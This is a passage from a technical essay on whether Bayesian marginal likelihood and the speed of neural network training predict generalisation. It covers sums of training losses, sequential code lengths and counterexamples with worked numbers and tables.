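Because the inputs are similar, they are easier to fit when they have the same label. Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in pairs of classes from MNIST and the CIFAR image dataset. True labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them and took longer to fit. As they replaced more labels with random ones, the complexity term rose with the test error. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) describes an earlier bound, computed from the marginal likelihood, that also rose with the share of random labels.

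The same expression is part of the marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process. With covariance matrix $C$ for the observed targets, including any noise,

$$-\log p(y) = \tfrac12\, y^\top C^{-1} y + \tfrac12 \log\det C + \tfrac n2 \log 2\pi .$$

Lyle and colleagues point out this overlap, and the chain rule explains what it has to do with learning from data. If $e_i$ is the error of the mean prediction for point $i$ given the earlier points, and $s_i^2$ is the variance of that prediction, then

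$$y^\top C^{-1} y = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{e_i^2}{s_i^2}, \qquad \log\det C = \sum_{i=1}^n \log s_i^2 .$$

For the equal labels above, with $C = H$, the two terms of the first sum are 2 and 1, and for the opposite labels they are 2 and 4. Arora and colleagues' complexity term is therefore a sum of squared one-step-ahead errors, each divided by the variance the model predicted. Unlike the error bound, the marginal likelihood also includes the determinant, which penalises a model for predicting large variances.

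### Steps and data points

Arora and colleagues measure speed in optimisation steps on a fixed dataset, whereas the marginal likelihood depends on how quickly predictions improve as data points arrive. These two speeds can move in opposite directions. Doubling the learning rate roughly halves the number of steps, as long as training remains stable, but does not change the marginal likelihood.

Doubling the scale of the network's output multiplies the kernel by four. For the equal labels, training then takes 15 steps instead of 67 and, if it starts from zero, ends at the same predictions. But the negative log marginal likelihood rises from 2.59 to 2.85, because the wider prior gives these labels less probability. Differences in training time between architectures can therefore reflect the scale of their kernels as much as how well the architectures suit the data.

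### How far the result reaches

The bound requires a squared loss. For classification, this means treating labels as real numbers with normal noise, so the marginal likelihood is a density for an arbitrary numerical coding of the classes, not their probability. He et al. found that the scale of the coded labels strongly affected their classifiers, and they used a held-out validation set to convert the outputs into class probabilities.

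As in linear regression, the exact marginal likelihood has a closed form, which here requires inverting the kernel matrix. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues report that computing and inverting this matrix was the bottleneck in their experiments, and that training a network took much less computation. The sampled bound could be useful in such cases, but only if the training runs, one for each data point, together take less computation than the exact calculation.

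Real networks are only approximately linear. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues measured clear deviations from the linear model at small widths on three large regression datasets, and the deviations shrank as the networks widened. Lee and colleagues found good agreement with the linear model even for some practical architectures. But the proofs require enormous widths. In Arora and colleagues' theorem on training speed, the width must grow at least as fast as the seventh power of the number of data points. For 1,000 points, that is $10^{21}$ before any other factors.

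A more basic limitation is that the tangent kernel is fixed before training, so the network can only recombine the features it started with. It cannot learn new ones, such as detectors for the strokes of a digit. Recent theoretical work removes this restriction. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) analyses two-layer Bayesian networks with about as many data points as parameters, where feature learning is possible. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) derives kernels that adapt to the data. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) uses large-deviation theory, the study of very improbable events, to describe feature learning in infinitely wide Bayesian networks.

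The sampled bound would still hold for such networks, since Jensen's inequality applies to draws from any posterior. But Corollary 3.4 uses gradient descent to produce the draws, and its proof requires the same kernel at every stage. If the kernel changes with each new data point, matching the starting function to the initial kernel no longer guarantees that gradient descent produces a posterior draw.

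## Do ordinary training losses predict how well a neural network generalises?

No theorem relates the sum of training losses to the marginal likelihood for the networks people normally train. But the sum has ranked network architectures well in experiments that held the other training settings fixed. Lyle and colleagues conjectured this relationship by analogy with the linear case.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the loss on a small group of examples, called a minibatch, and then changes the weights slightly to reduce that loss. One pass over the training data is an epoch. If an epoch has $B$ steps and $\ell_{t,b}$ is the loss on minibatch $b$ in epoch $t$ just before the step, the *sum of training losses* after $T$ epochs is

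$$\mathrm{SOTL} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac1B \sum_{b=1}^{B} \ell_{t,b} .$$

The marginal likelihood is high if learning from earlier data points improves the predictions for later ones. Lyle and colleagues expected something similar of SGD. If a step on one minibatch also lowers the loss on the others, the training loss falls quickly and its sum over training stays small.

### From the theorem to the conjecture

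The bound for linear models is computed by scoring each new data point with a sample from the posterior. Gradient descent produces this sample by training to convergence on all the earlier points. SGD on an ordinary network neither samples from the posterior nor trains to convergence on the earlier points before scoring the next one.

First, it follows a single set of weights from a random start, which is not a draw from the posterior. The total loss can then fall below the negative log marginal likelihood, when it should be an upper bound. If both observations are 0 in the two-point example with prior variance 1, a run that starts at $w = 0$ has no squared error, so its total loss is 1.84, while the exact negative log marginal likelihood is 2.39.

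Second, SGD takes only one step per minibatch, before the weights have converged, so the sum depends on the learning rate. If both observations equal 2 and $w$ starts at 0, the first loss is 2 (leaving out the constant). A learning rate of 0.5 moves $w$ to 1, which makes the second loss 0.5. A learning rate of 1 moves $w$ to 2, which makes the second loss zero. The sum drops from 2.5 to 2, although the prior and the likelihood are the same.

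Learning-rate schedules complicate this further. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, as practitioners often do, can improve the final network considerably but affects only the last terms of the sum. Lyle also warns that dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight regularisation can break the relationship between training speed and generalisation. Both can make the training loss fall more slowly without making the final predictions worse.

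### Only the first epoch uses new data

The most serious difference is that SGD usually goes through the same data many times. A minibatch's loss is an unbiased estimate of the current generalisation risk only in the first epoch, when the network hasn't yet trained on those examples.

In the two-point example with a learning rate of 0.5, the losses in the second epoch are 0.125 and 0.03, but no value of $w$ can have an expected loss below 0.5 on new observations, because the noise alone contributes that much. In a more extreme case, Blier and Ollivier (2018) note in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that common image classifiers can reach 100% training accuracy on random labels. The losses in late epochs are then close to zero, even though the training labels carry no information about new ones.

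Lyle's thesis explains why later epochs might still be informative. A minibatch's current loss equals its loss at the start of training plus the changes caused by all the steps since. Lyle calls the effect of a step on another example's loss *interference*. In the example above, the first step changes the loss on the second observation from 2 to 0.5, an interference of −1.5. Lyle conjectures that the interference between training minibatches remains a good estimate of the change in validation loss, because training alters a network's predictions more easily than the structure of its gradients.

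To test this, Lyle trained several architectures on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and measured how each step changed the loss on 5,000 training images not used in that step and on 5,000 validation images. Even after several epochs, the average changes on the two sets were too close to tell apart given the variation between steps. The loss on the minibatch used for the step changed far more.

A small bias per step can still add up. If the training loss falls by 0.0001 more per step than the validation loss, the difference after 10,000 steps is 1. In later epochs, the losses also include the large direct effect of earlier steps that trained on the same examples. So the measurement makes the conjecture more plausible early in training than over a long run.

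### Clothing images and linear combinations

Lyle and colleagues tested the sum of training losses on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks of various sizes until convergence, and combined the networks' outputs in a linear layer with one weight per network. They trained each network on its own loss in one version, and all of them on the loss of the combined prediction in the other. Averaged over 10 runs, networks with a lower sum had a lower test loss in both versions, and networks with a lower test loss received larger weights.

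When the networks share a loss, their weights in the combination may partly cause this pattern. Each network's gradient is proportional to its weight, so a network that gets a large weight early also learns faster. This feedback cannot explain the same pattern in the separately trained networks. However, the set of architectures was small, and some may have suited images better, which would improve both training speed and test loss.

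In a second experiment, Lyle and colleagues studied a single network with two hidden layers of 200 units each and 10 outputs, one for each class. For each class, they ranked the 200 units of the last hidden layer by the size of their final weight for that class and divided them into groups of 10. They then trained a simple classifier on each group's outputs at several points during training and added up its losses. Groups with larger weights had lower sums, and the same was true on CIFAR-10.

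The paper suggests that SGD may therefore select good subnetworks much as Bayesian model selection selects good models. But a hidden unit's gradient depends on its outgoing weights, so here the weights unavoidably affect what the unit learns. The experiment cannot distinguish between SGD giving large weights to predictive units and units becoming predictive because their weights are large.

### Ranking architectures by training loss

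The largest tests come from neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good network design among thousands or more. Training every candidate fully takes too much computation, so researchers need to predict early which will do well. *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search* (Ru, Schut and colleagues, 2020) used the sum of training losses for this. It also tested a sum over only the last $E$ epochs and a weighted sum that multiplies the loss from $j$ epochs ago by $\gamma^j$.

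They compared these scores with each architecture's final test accuracy, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Their candidates included:

- 6,466 distinct architectures from NAS-Bench-201, trained on three image datasets
- 5,000 small and 450 large networks from the DARTS search space
- 50,000 variants of the ResNet and ResNeXt designs
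- 552 randomly wired networks, trained to recognise flowers

With at most half the full training time, the last-epoch and weighted sums ranked architectures better than validation accuracy at the same epoch. They also outperformed a method that extrapolates learning curves, which first needs about 100 fully trained architectures. Some scores that need no training ranked architectures better than the sums did for the first six or seven epochs, but they were unreliable across search spaces. SynFlow, for example, had a correlation of 0.74 on NAS-Bench-201 but below 0.2 on DARTS.

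Ru and colleagues also tested a faster kind of search, in which all candidates share the weights of one large network. Each candidate starts from these weights and trains for 100 more minibatches. The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over three shared networks, with the accuracy that the candidates reach when trained separately from scratch. The middle column names the method used to train the shared network.

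| Search space | Shared training | Sum of training losses | Sum of validation losses | Single minibatch loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | RandNAS | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | FairNAS | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | MultiPaths | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| DARTS | RandNAS | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The sum of training losses beat validation accuracy in all four cases. But in two of them, summed validation losses did equally well, which suggests that much of the benefit there came from adding up many noisy losses. Lyle's thesis explains the method in general the same way: averaging over a whole epoch introduces a small bias but removes a lot of noise. On DARTS, the ten architectures with the best sums averaged 93.64% accuracy, compared with 93.20% for the ten with the best validation accuracy, so the practical gain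 was modest.

### What the ranking has to do with evidence

Ru and colleagues motivate their score by substituting the sampled lower bound into Germain and colleagues' PAC-Bayes bound, but acknowledge that their networks are not the Bayesian models for which this substitution works. Their results also differ from what one would expect from the marginal likelihood.

In experiments that varied the number of epochs in the sum, using only the most recent epoch always gave the best ranking. The marginal likelihood includes every loss from the first data point on, and the early losses often determine which model scores higher. A score that ranks models better without the early losses is therefore closer to an estimate of current performance than to the marginal likelihood.

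The weighted sum complicates this conclusion. It did better than the last-epoch sum at the very start of training, so early losses do contain some information. Ru and colleagues recommend $\gamma = 0.999$, which in their formula leaves a loss from 100 epochs ago with 90% of its original weight. The weighted sum is then almost the same as the plain sum, which is hard to reconcile with the advantage of a one-epoch window.

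The scores also predict accuracy rather than negative log-likelihood. Three architectures trained on CIFAR-100 had validation accuracies of 70%, 67% and 64%, with average training losses of 0.05, 0.31 and 0.69 over the last ten epochs. Their validation losses were in the opposite order, with the most accurate network having the highest loss. A network trained for a long time becomes very confident, so each remaining mistake produces a large loss. The sum of training losses would have ranked these three networks backwards by negative log-likelihood, which is the measure that the marginal likelihood and the PAC-Bayes bounds use.

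Validation accuracy becomes the better guide near the end of training, and Ru and colleagues call it the gold standard for fully trained networks. Their scores become less precise once many candidates have training losses near zero. To avoid this, they suggest fully training at least ten sample architectures, finding the earliest epoch at which any of them has a training loss below 0.1, and stopping at 90% of that epoch. They compared only architectures trained with identical settings and left comparisons across learning rates and other hyperparameters to future work.

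### Code lengths of deep networks

Counting only the loss on each example's first appearance avoids the problem of repeated data, because every loss then comes from unseen data. The total is a sequential code length, as in the minimum description length principle. It is not the marginal likelihood of a Bayesian neural network, because the predictions come from a network trained in the ordinary way.

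Blier and Ollivier computed such code lengths for image labels, assuming the receiver already has the images. They divided the data into blocks and encoded the labels of each block after the first using a network trained from scratch on all the earlier blocks. They compared the resulting code length with that of a variational code, which is an upper bound on the negative log marginal likelihood of a Bayesian network. This length is the sum of a fit term and a KL divergence, computed for an approximate posterior.

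| Code for the labels | MNIST (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 199 | 166 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Sequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The sequential code uses only about 0.07 bits per MNIST label. The networks with the shortest sequential codes also had high test accuracies (99.5% on MNIST and 93.3% on CIFAR-10). The shortest variational codes came from smaller networks, which reached only 66.5% on CIFAR-10. Blier and Ollivier could not tell whether the approximate posterior was poor or the exact marginal likelihood would also have been low.

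A network cannot get a good score by fitting random labels. With $K$ equally likely classes, any code for $n$ random labels needs at least $n \log_2 K - 11$ bits with a probability of about 99.9%, so training cannot produce an appreciable saving.

*Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) obtained shorter codes without retraining from scratch. The network predicts each new minibatch before training on it, and only the losses from these predictions count towards the code length. Between new minibatches, the network also trains on old ones. This reduced the code length for CIFAR-10 from 31,400 to 22,100 nats (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

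Their results for ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs, show how well code length ranks architectures. The table also gives test errors after ordinary training on the full dataset.

| Architecture | Code length (million nats) | Test error, sequential training | Test error, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 1.97 | 28.2% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.21 | 29.1% | 28.7% |
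| ResNet-34 | 2.35 | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| DeiT-S | 2.73 | 31.7% | 28.1% |

Among the three ResNets, which are convolutional networks of different depths, those with shorter codes have lower errors. DeiT-S is a transformer, which has fewer built-in assumptions about images. It has the longest code, which includes predictions made after seeing little data, but after ordinary training it has a lower error than two of the ResNets.

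In the opposite case, code length separates models that predict equally well. Bornschein and colleagues overlaid three handwritten digits in red, green and blue and used the red digit as the label. After training on 100,000 such images, networks given only the red channel and networks given all three had nearly the same held-out performance. But the code for the red-only network was about 300 nats shorter, mostly because of the first 2,000 images, when the other networks had yet to learn which colours to ignore. Interpreted as a Bayes factor, this difference is overwhelming evidence for the red-only model, which is the correct one.

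Bornschein and colleagues found that sequential training generally gave worse final test performance than ordinary training. They attribute part of this to the known problem that a network often generalises less well when it continues training after data are added than when it is retrained from scratch. It is also unclear how to lower the learning rate over time when new data keep arriving.

### Training in a single pass

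If a training run uses every example only once, its recorded losses already add up to a sequential code length. Developers of large language models often come close to this, because they have enough text to use most of it only once. Using each example once removes the first of the problems with repeated data, but the learning rate and its schedule still affect the code length.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses such a run to estimate how much information a model has absorbed. Like *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, it takes the area between the loss curve and the final loss, and it calls the estimate useful but not rigorous. Blier and Ollivier had informally interpreted the same quantity as the information that the trained parameters contain about the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind, in which the regret of the sequential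 code is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. That length is measured relative to the distribution of trained parameters that the learning algorithm produces for the given inputs.

### Tracking the entropy of a training run

A different approach gives a true lower bound on the log marginal likelihood of a neural network. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference*, treat the weights after $s$ training steps as a draw from a distribution $q_s$. One could sample from $q_s$ by drawing initial weights from the prior and training for $s$ steps. For any distribution $q$,

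$$\log p(D) \ge \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(D, w)\big] + S[q],$$

where the entropy $S[q]$ measures how widely $q$ spreads. The right-hand side is minus the sum of the fit term and the KL divergence from the prior, which reaches $\log p(D)$ only at the exact posterior.

A single training run gives an estimate of the first term. Estimating the entropy requires knowing how much each step contracts the distribution. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ changes the entropy by the average of $\log|\det(I - \alpha H)|$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Computing this determinant exactly is impractical for large networks, but two products of $H$ with a random vector give a good estimate when $\alpha$ is small.

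In the two-point example with prior variance 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, each step multiplies the distance between $w$ and the best fit by 0.8, which narrows the distribution by 20%. The exact negative log marginal likelihood is 3.72.

| Training steps | Fit term | KL from prior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.84 | 0 | 6.84 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 1.17 | 3.85 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 3.33 | 5.23 |
| 20 | 1.84 | 5.92 | 7.76 |

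The bound is nearly exact after four steps. After that, the fit hardly improves but the distribution keeps shrinking towards a single point, so the bound gets worse without limit. Maclaurin and colleagues use this as a Bayesian argument for early stopping. On a small dataset of Boston house prices, their estimate peaked at about the step where the test error was lowest.

The method was less successful at choosing a network's size. On 50,000 MNIST digits, the estimate began to fall beyond 30 hidden units, while the test likelihood was highest at 300. Maclaurin and colleagues suspect that the bound penalises weights that mattered early in training and later became irrelevant. They also modified SGD to preserve entropy. This raised the bound when the modification was moderate, but it made the test error worse. They conclude that a validation set remains more practical.

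### Fast as in few steps

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) proved a similar-sounding result in *Train faster, generalize better*, but it concerns the number of gradient steps. Their proof relies on *stability*, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes the trained model's losses.

Suppose SGD runs on two training sets of size $n$ that differ in one example. A step with learning rate $\alpha_t$ uses that example with probability $1/n$. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between parameter settings, such a step moves the two runs apart by at most $2L\alpha_t$. For a smooth convex loss and small enough learning rates, steps on shared examples do not move them further apart. On average, the two models' losses therefore differ by at most

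$$\frac{2L^2}{n} \sum_t \alpha_t ,$$

and this also limits the expected difference between generalisation risk and empirical risk. With $L = 1$ and a constant learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 0.02 after one epoch and 0.2 after ten. One of the paper's reviewers for the ICML conference noted that the analysis still applies after several passes over the data, unlike classical results.

Hardt and colleagues also prove a version for non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks. In a thesis, Lyle objects that this kind of bound becomes vacuous after the first epoch, when most networks still have much to learn.

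The theorem limits the difference between training and test loss, so a low bound does not imply good predictions. An untrained network, for example, has taken no steps and has an expected difference of zero. Ru and colleagues point out that the bound also cannot distinguish between two networks that train for the same number of steps but reach a low loss at different rates, a difference that the sum of training losses measures.

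## Do models that learn faster have a higher marginal likelihood and generalise better?

Lyle and colleagues define training speed as the number of data points a model needs to form an accurate posterior, and they write that models which train faster "will obtain a higher marginal likelihood". Lotfi and colleagues dispute this with examples in which the faster learner has the lower marginal likelihood. Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "faster". If it means having a lower total prediction loss, the claim is true by definition. The claim can be false under two other meanings, including Lyle and colleagues' definition. The faster model does not always predict new data better, whichever of the three meanings is used.

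### Three meanings of speed

A model can learn fast in three ways:

- *Low cumulative loss*: its losses over the whole dataset have a small sum.
- *Steep improvement*: its loss falls a long way from where it started.
- *Few points to a given accuracy*: its loss drops below some fixed level early.

Lyle and colleagues use all three: few points in their definition, cumulative loss when they treat the marginal likelihood as an area under a curve, and steep improvement in their conjecture about SGD.

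Only cumulative loss is the same thing as the marginal likelihood, by the sum identity. For steep improvement, let $\ell_i$ be the sequential prediction loss on point $i$. Then

$$-\log p(D \mid M) = n\,\ell_1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_1 - \ell_i).$$

The last sum is the model's total improvement on its first loss. A large improvement lowers the total loss, but a high first loss raises it, and a model with a high first loss also has more room to improve. Lotfi and colleagues similarly object that the claim seems to assume that all models start from the same loss on the first data point.

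The number of data points a model needs to reach a given accuracy has a similar weakness. It measures when the loss crosses a threshold, but not how high the loss was before or how far it fell afterwards.

### A diffuse prior that learns faster

The two-point example already contains a counterexample. Both observations are 2, and a third observation, also 2, serves as a test of prediction.

| | Narrow prior ($t = 1$) | Diffuse prior ($t = 100$) |
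|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first observation | 2.27 | 3.25 |
| Loss on the second observation | 1.46 | 1.26 |
| Total, $-\log p(D \mid M)$ | 3.72 | 4.51 |
| Fall in loss from first to second | 0.81 | 1.98 |
| Observations needed for a loss below 1.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss on the third observation | 1.23 | 1.12 |

The model with the diffuse prior improves more than twice as much, reaches a loss of 1.3 after fewer observations and predicts the third observation better. But its marginal likelihood is lower because its first loss is higher.

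The diffuse model's steep improvement and low marginal likelihood both come from the sharp contraction in its uncertainty about $w$. The first observation reduces its standard deviation from 10 to about 1, while the narrow model's falls only from 1 to 0.71. Lotfi and colleagues associate fast training with this kind of rapid contraction, which the Occam factor penalises.

With an even wider prior, $t = 10{,}000$, the three losses are 5.52, 1.27 and 1.12. The improvement from first to second doubles again, to 4.26, but the later predictions are practically the same as with $t = 100$. Widening the prior can therefore make a model's loss fall as steeply as one likes, but it keeps lowering the marginal likelihood and doesn't improve the model's predictions.

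The steeper learner doesn't always predict better. If the third observation were 0 instead of 2, the loss on it would be 1.73 for the narrow prior and 2.44 for the diffuse one. The diffuse prior does better on the third observation in the example only because its prediction depends almost entirely on the first two, which happened to predict the third well.

### Models that start from the same loss

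If two models have the same first loss, the formula above implies that the one with the larger average improvement has the higher marginal likelihood. So the claim about steep improvement is correct in this case, provided that one measures improvement over the whole dataset.

Classification often meets this condition. If a Bayesian classifier's prior treats all $K$ classes alike, its averaged prediction for the first label is $1/K$ for each class. With ten classes, the first loss is then $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ for every architecture. Ordinarily trained neural networks also usually start near this value, because their initial outputs favour no class strongly. The objection about unequal starts therefore matters more for regression and density estimation than for image classification.

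Even if two models start with the same loss, the one that reaches a given accuracy with fewer data points may not end with the lower total loss. Suppose one model has losses of 3.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and another has 3.0, 1.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8. The first model's loss falls below 1.2 after one data point, and the second's after two. After four points the first model also has the lower total, 6.0 against 6.1. After five, the second model has the lower total, 6.9 against 7.0, and it has predicted better since the third point. For the claim to hold at every dataset size, the learning curves must not cross in this way.

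Lyle and colleagues' comparison of convolutional and fully connected kernels on MNIST cannot separate the three meanings. The convolutional model had a lower loss from the first image onwards, so it was not a fast learner making up for a bad start.

### Estimating the mean of a normal distribution

For their simplest counterexample, Lotfi and colleagues use the same kind of model as in the two-point example, with normal observations of variance 1 and a normal prior on the mean. They vary the centre and variance of the prior.

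They first keep the centre at 0 and increase the variance. Beyond a variance of about 10, the predictions of the fitted model hardly change, but the marginal likelihood keeps falling. The formula for the model shows why. Let $\bar y$ be the average of $n$ observations. The part of the negative log marginal likelihood that depends on the prior variance $t$ is

$$\tfrac12 \log(1 + nt) + \frac{n\,\bar y^2}{2(1 + nt)} .$$

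For large $t$ the second term is close to zero, while the first grows by $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ whenever $t$ increases a hundredfold. The prediction for a new point has mean $n\bar y/(n + 1/t)$ and variance $1 + 1/(n + 1/t)$, and neither changes much once $1/t$ is small compared with $n$.

In another comparison, Lotfi and colleagues found that models with three different prior variances made almost identical predictions after five data points. The marginal likelihood was still much higher for a variance of 0.6, because that prior predicted the first point best. Choosing that variance would not harm a user who wanted only good predictions, but the size of the difference in marginal likelihood would be a poor guide to how much the choice matters.

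A third comparison is more serious because the worse predictor has the higher marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues gave one model a prior with mean 2 and variance 0.07, which made it fit poorly. A second model, with a vaguer prior, fitted well but had a lower marginal likelihood. The second model also learned faster, based on learning curves averaged over 100 orderings of the data.

A prior variance of 0.07 gives the prior as much weight as about 14 observations, so the model's estimate moves away from 2 only slowly. Suppose that the true mean is 1, and compare this prior with the diffuse one from the two-point example, which has mean 0 and variance 100. On average, the diffuse prior's loss is 1.35 higher on the first observation, 0.07 lower on the second and 0.17 lower on the third. It stays lower on every later observation, but its total loss doesn't become the lower of the two until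 the tenth. With one to nine observations, the expected log marginal likelihood is therefore higher for the prior centred on 2, although the model with the diffuse prior would predict the next observation better.

### A curve made of waves

The same conflict can last much longer in a model with more parameters. Lotfi and colleagues built curves from sine and cosine waves,

$$f(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \big[a_d \sin(dx) + b_d \cos(dx)\big],$$

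where $D$ is the order of the model. They generated data from a curve of order 9, drawing each pair of coefficients from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/d^2$, so that the faster waves were usually small. They then sampled 100 inputs between 0 and 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

They fitted an order-3 model, which cannot represent the true curve exactly, and an order-9 model, which can. Both had a standard normal prior on every coefficient. After 100 points the order-9 model fitted the true curve much better than the order-3 model, whose curve was too simple. But the log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for order 3 and 28.9 for order 9, a Bayes factor of about 65 billion to 1 in favour of the order-3 model, which predicted worse.

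A predictor that knew the true curve would score about 88 on average, the highest average the noise allows. The order-3 model therefore lost about 35 while learning, and the order-9 model lost about 60.

The order-9 model's prior causes much of this loss. Under a standard normal prior, the slope of a random order-9 curve has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + 9^2} \approx 17$ at every input, compared with 3.7 for order 3 and only 1.2 for the distribution that generated the true curve. Because the order-9 prior favours curves that oscillate steeply, a few observations do little to constrain the curve between them, and many more are needed before the posterior concentrates on smooth curves.

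Lotfi and colleagues averaged the two learning curves over 200 orderings of the data. They report that the order-9 model became the better predictor after about 50 points (60 in a figure caption). Its marginal likelihood did not overtake the other model's until about 297 points.

| Data points | Better predictor of the next point | Higher marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | Order 3 | Order 3 |
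| 50 to 296 | Order 9 | Order 3 |
| 297 or more | Order 9 | Order 9 |

This is the catch-up phenomenon that Van Erven and colleagues found in the text of a novel. The order-9 model's deficit of 24.9 at 100 points takes another 197 points to disappear because its predictive advantage averages only about 0.13 per point.

The marginal likelihood therefore does not become a steadily better or worse guide to generalisation as the amount of data increases. With very few points, the total loss consists only of early losses, which are usually a fair guide to the next one. With an intermediate amount, the total still includes early losses that no longer describe the model. With a great deal of data, those losses are a negligible part of the total. Someone with a single dataset cannot easily tell from the marginal likelihood alone which stage the comparison has reached. The learning curves are more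 informative because they show whether one model started badly and then moved ahead.

### Six image classifiers

Lotfi and colleagues also looked for crossing learning curves among neural networks. They trained LeNet, ResNet-6, GoogLeNet, DenseNet121, ResNet-18 and VGG19 on random subsets of CIFAR-10 with 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 45,000 images. The networks ranged from about 62,000 parameters (LeNet) to about 20 million (VGG19). At each subset size, they ranked the networks by the test accuracy of an approximate Bayesian model average over 20 posterior samples.

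Some networks that ranked well with little data fell behind with more, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. In the main text, DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet are the fast learners, and ResNet-18 and VGG19 overtake them. In the appendix and the figure caption, VGG19 and GoogLeNet are the fast learners, and ResNet-18 and DenseNet121 overtake them. In both versions, GoogLeNet learns faster than ResNet-18 but generalises worse on the larger datasets.

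In this experiment, a fast learner is a network that is accurate with few data points, which is close to Lyle and colleagues' definition. The reversal is good evidence that learning fast in this sense does not guarantee better generalisation later. It is unsurprising, because networks with different built-in assumptions about images often need different amounts of data, as the transformer and the ResNets did in Bornschein and colleagues' ImageNet experiment.

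The experiment is weaker evidence about the marginal likelihood. Across the six networks, the estimated log marginal likelihood correlated positively with test log-likelihood on small datasets and negatively on larger ones, the same pattern as in the first two stages of the wave example. But the estimates came from a Laplace approximation that heavily penalised networks with many parameters, which may explain part of the negative correlation. Six architectures is also a very small sample, since two unrelated rankings of six items have a rank correlation of at least 0.6 in absolute value about a quarter of the time.

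The training images were also randomly flipped and cropped. Lotfi and colleagues remove such data augmentation from a different experiment because, they say, it has no clear Bayesian interpretation. The exactly solvable examples are therefore stronger evidence against the general claim about marginal likelihood than the networks are, and the networks are mainly evidence about learning speed and accuracy.

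### Would a better prior remove the conflict?

One reply to the counterexamples is that the models have bad priors. In the wave example, Lotfi and colleagues replaced the order-9 model's standard normal prior with the distribution that generated the coefficients. This reduced the prior standard deviation at the highest frequency from 1 to 1/81. With 100 data points, the corrected model made almost the same predictions as the original order-9 model, and its marginal likelihood was about as high as the order-3 model's. With few points, the corrected model also predicted about as well as the order-3 model.

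The same remedy works in the two-point example. With a prior variance of 3.5, the losses on three observations that all equal 2 are 2.12, 1.26 and 1.12. The last two losses match the diffuse prior's to two decimal places. The first two add up to 3.38, which is lower than the narrow prior's 3.72. So a model can have a high marginal likelihood and still predict as well as the faster learner.

The corrected order-9 model did well on both small and large datasets, and Lotfi and colleagues use this to question the conventional advice to match model size to dataset size. The order-9 model has 18 coefficients to the order-3 model's 6, but its prior favours smoother curves. In a talk on model choice, Fortuin (2026) argues more generally that simplicity has no practical universal definition, because it is always relative to a prior belief or a system of representation.

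However, this reply does not fully defend the marginal likelihood. The corrected prior was the true distribution of the coefficients, which a user would not know, and the variance of 3.5 maximises the marginal likelihood of the same two observations. Lotfi and colleagues accept that a good prior would make the problem less severe, but point out that people select models because they are unsure which prior is reasonable. If all the candidates have poor priors, the one with the highest marginal likelihood may just be the one whose prior harms early predictions least.

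Kirsch separates misspecification, which limits a model however much data is available, from *prior-data conflict*, a mismatch between a model's prior and the observed data whose effect fades as data accumulate. The order-3 model is misspecified, while the order-9 model contains the truth but has an unsuitable prior. When one model has the first problem and its competitor has the second, scores that average losses along the learning curve can favour the wrong model. Kirsch applies this criticism to the sums of training losses that Lyle, Ru and their colleagues use, and to the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first part of the curve. Leaving out early losses helps only if the rest of the curve reflects how the models will predict on later data.

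### Would more data remove it?

The other reply is that, with enough data, the marginal likelihood usually selects the true model if it is among the candidates. Lotfi and colleagues agree, and in their wave example this happens at about 297 points.

The two priors in the small example are a different case, since both models contain the true value of $w$ and neither is more correct. If that value is 2, the gap between their expected total losses approaches about 0.32 rather than zero, because the Bayes factor approaches the ratio of their prior densities there, $0.054/0.039 \approx 1.4$. This lasting preference for the narrow prior does no harm in the long run, because the two models' predictions converge.

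If none of the candidates is true, the average loss per point still eventually depends on how close each model can get to the truth. But these results are asymptotic and don't establish how much data is enough. In the wave example, the order-9 model needed about six times as many points to have the higher marginal likelihood as it did to become the better predictor. For the six image classifiers, Lotfi and colleagues say that even the full training sets are "nowhere near any regime" where the asymptotic result would apply.

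## Is the marginal likelihood a good criterion for choosing neural networks and hyperparameters?

The marginal likelihood is a practical way to tune a few hyperparameters without validation data. It is less reliable for choosing among neural networks, because it depends strongly on the prior and the usual approximations add further errors. Lotfi and colleagues propose a version that leaves out the losses on the first data points. This fixes some of the problems, but for neural networks it is close to an ordinary hold-out test.

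### Tuning on the training data alone

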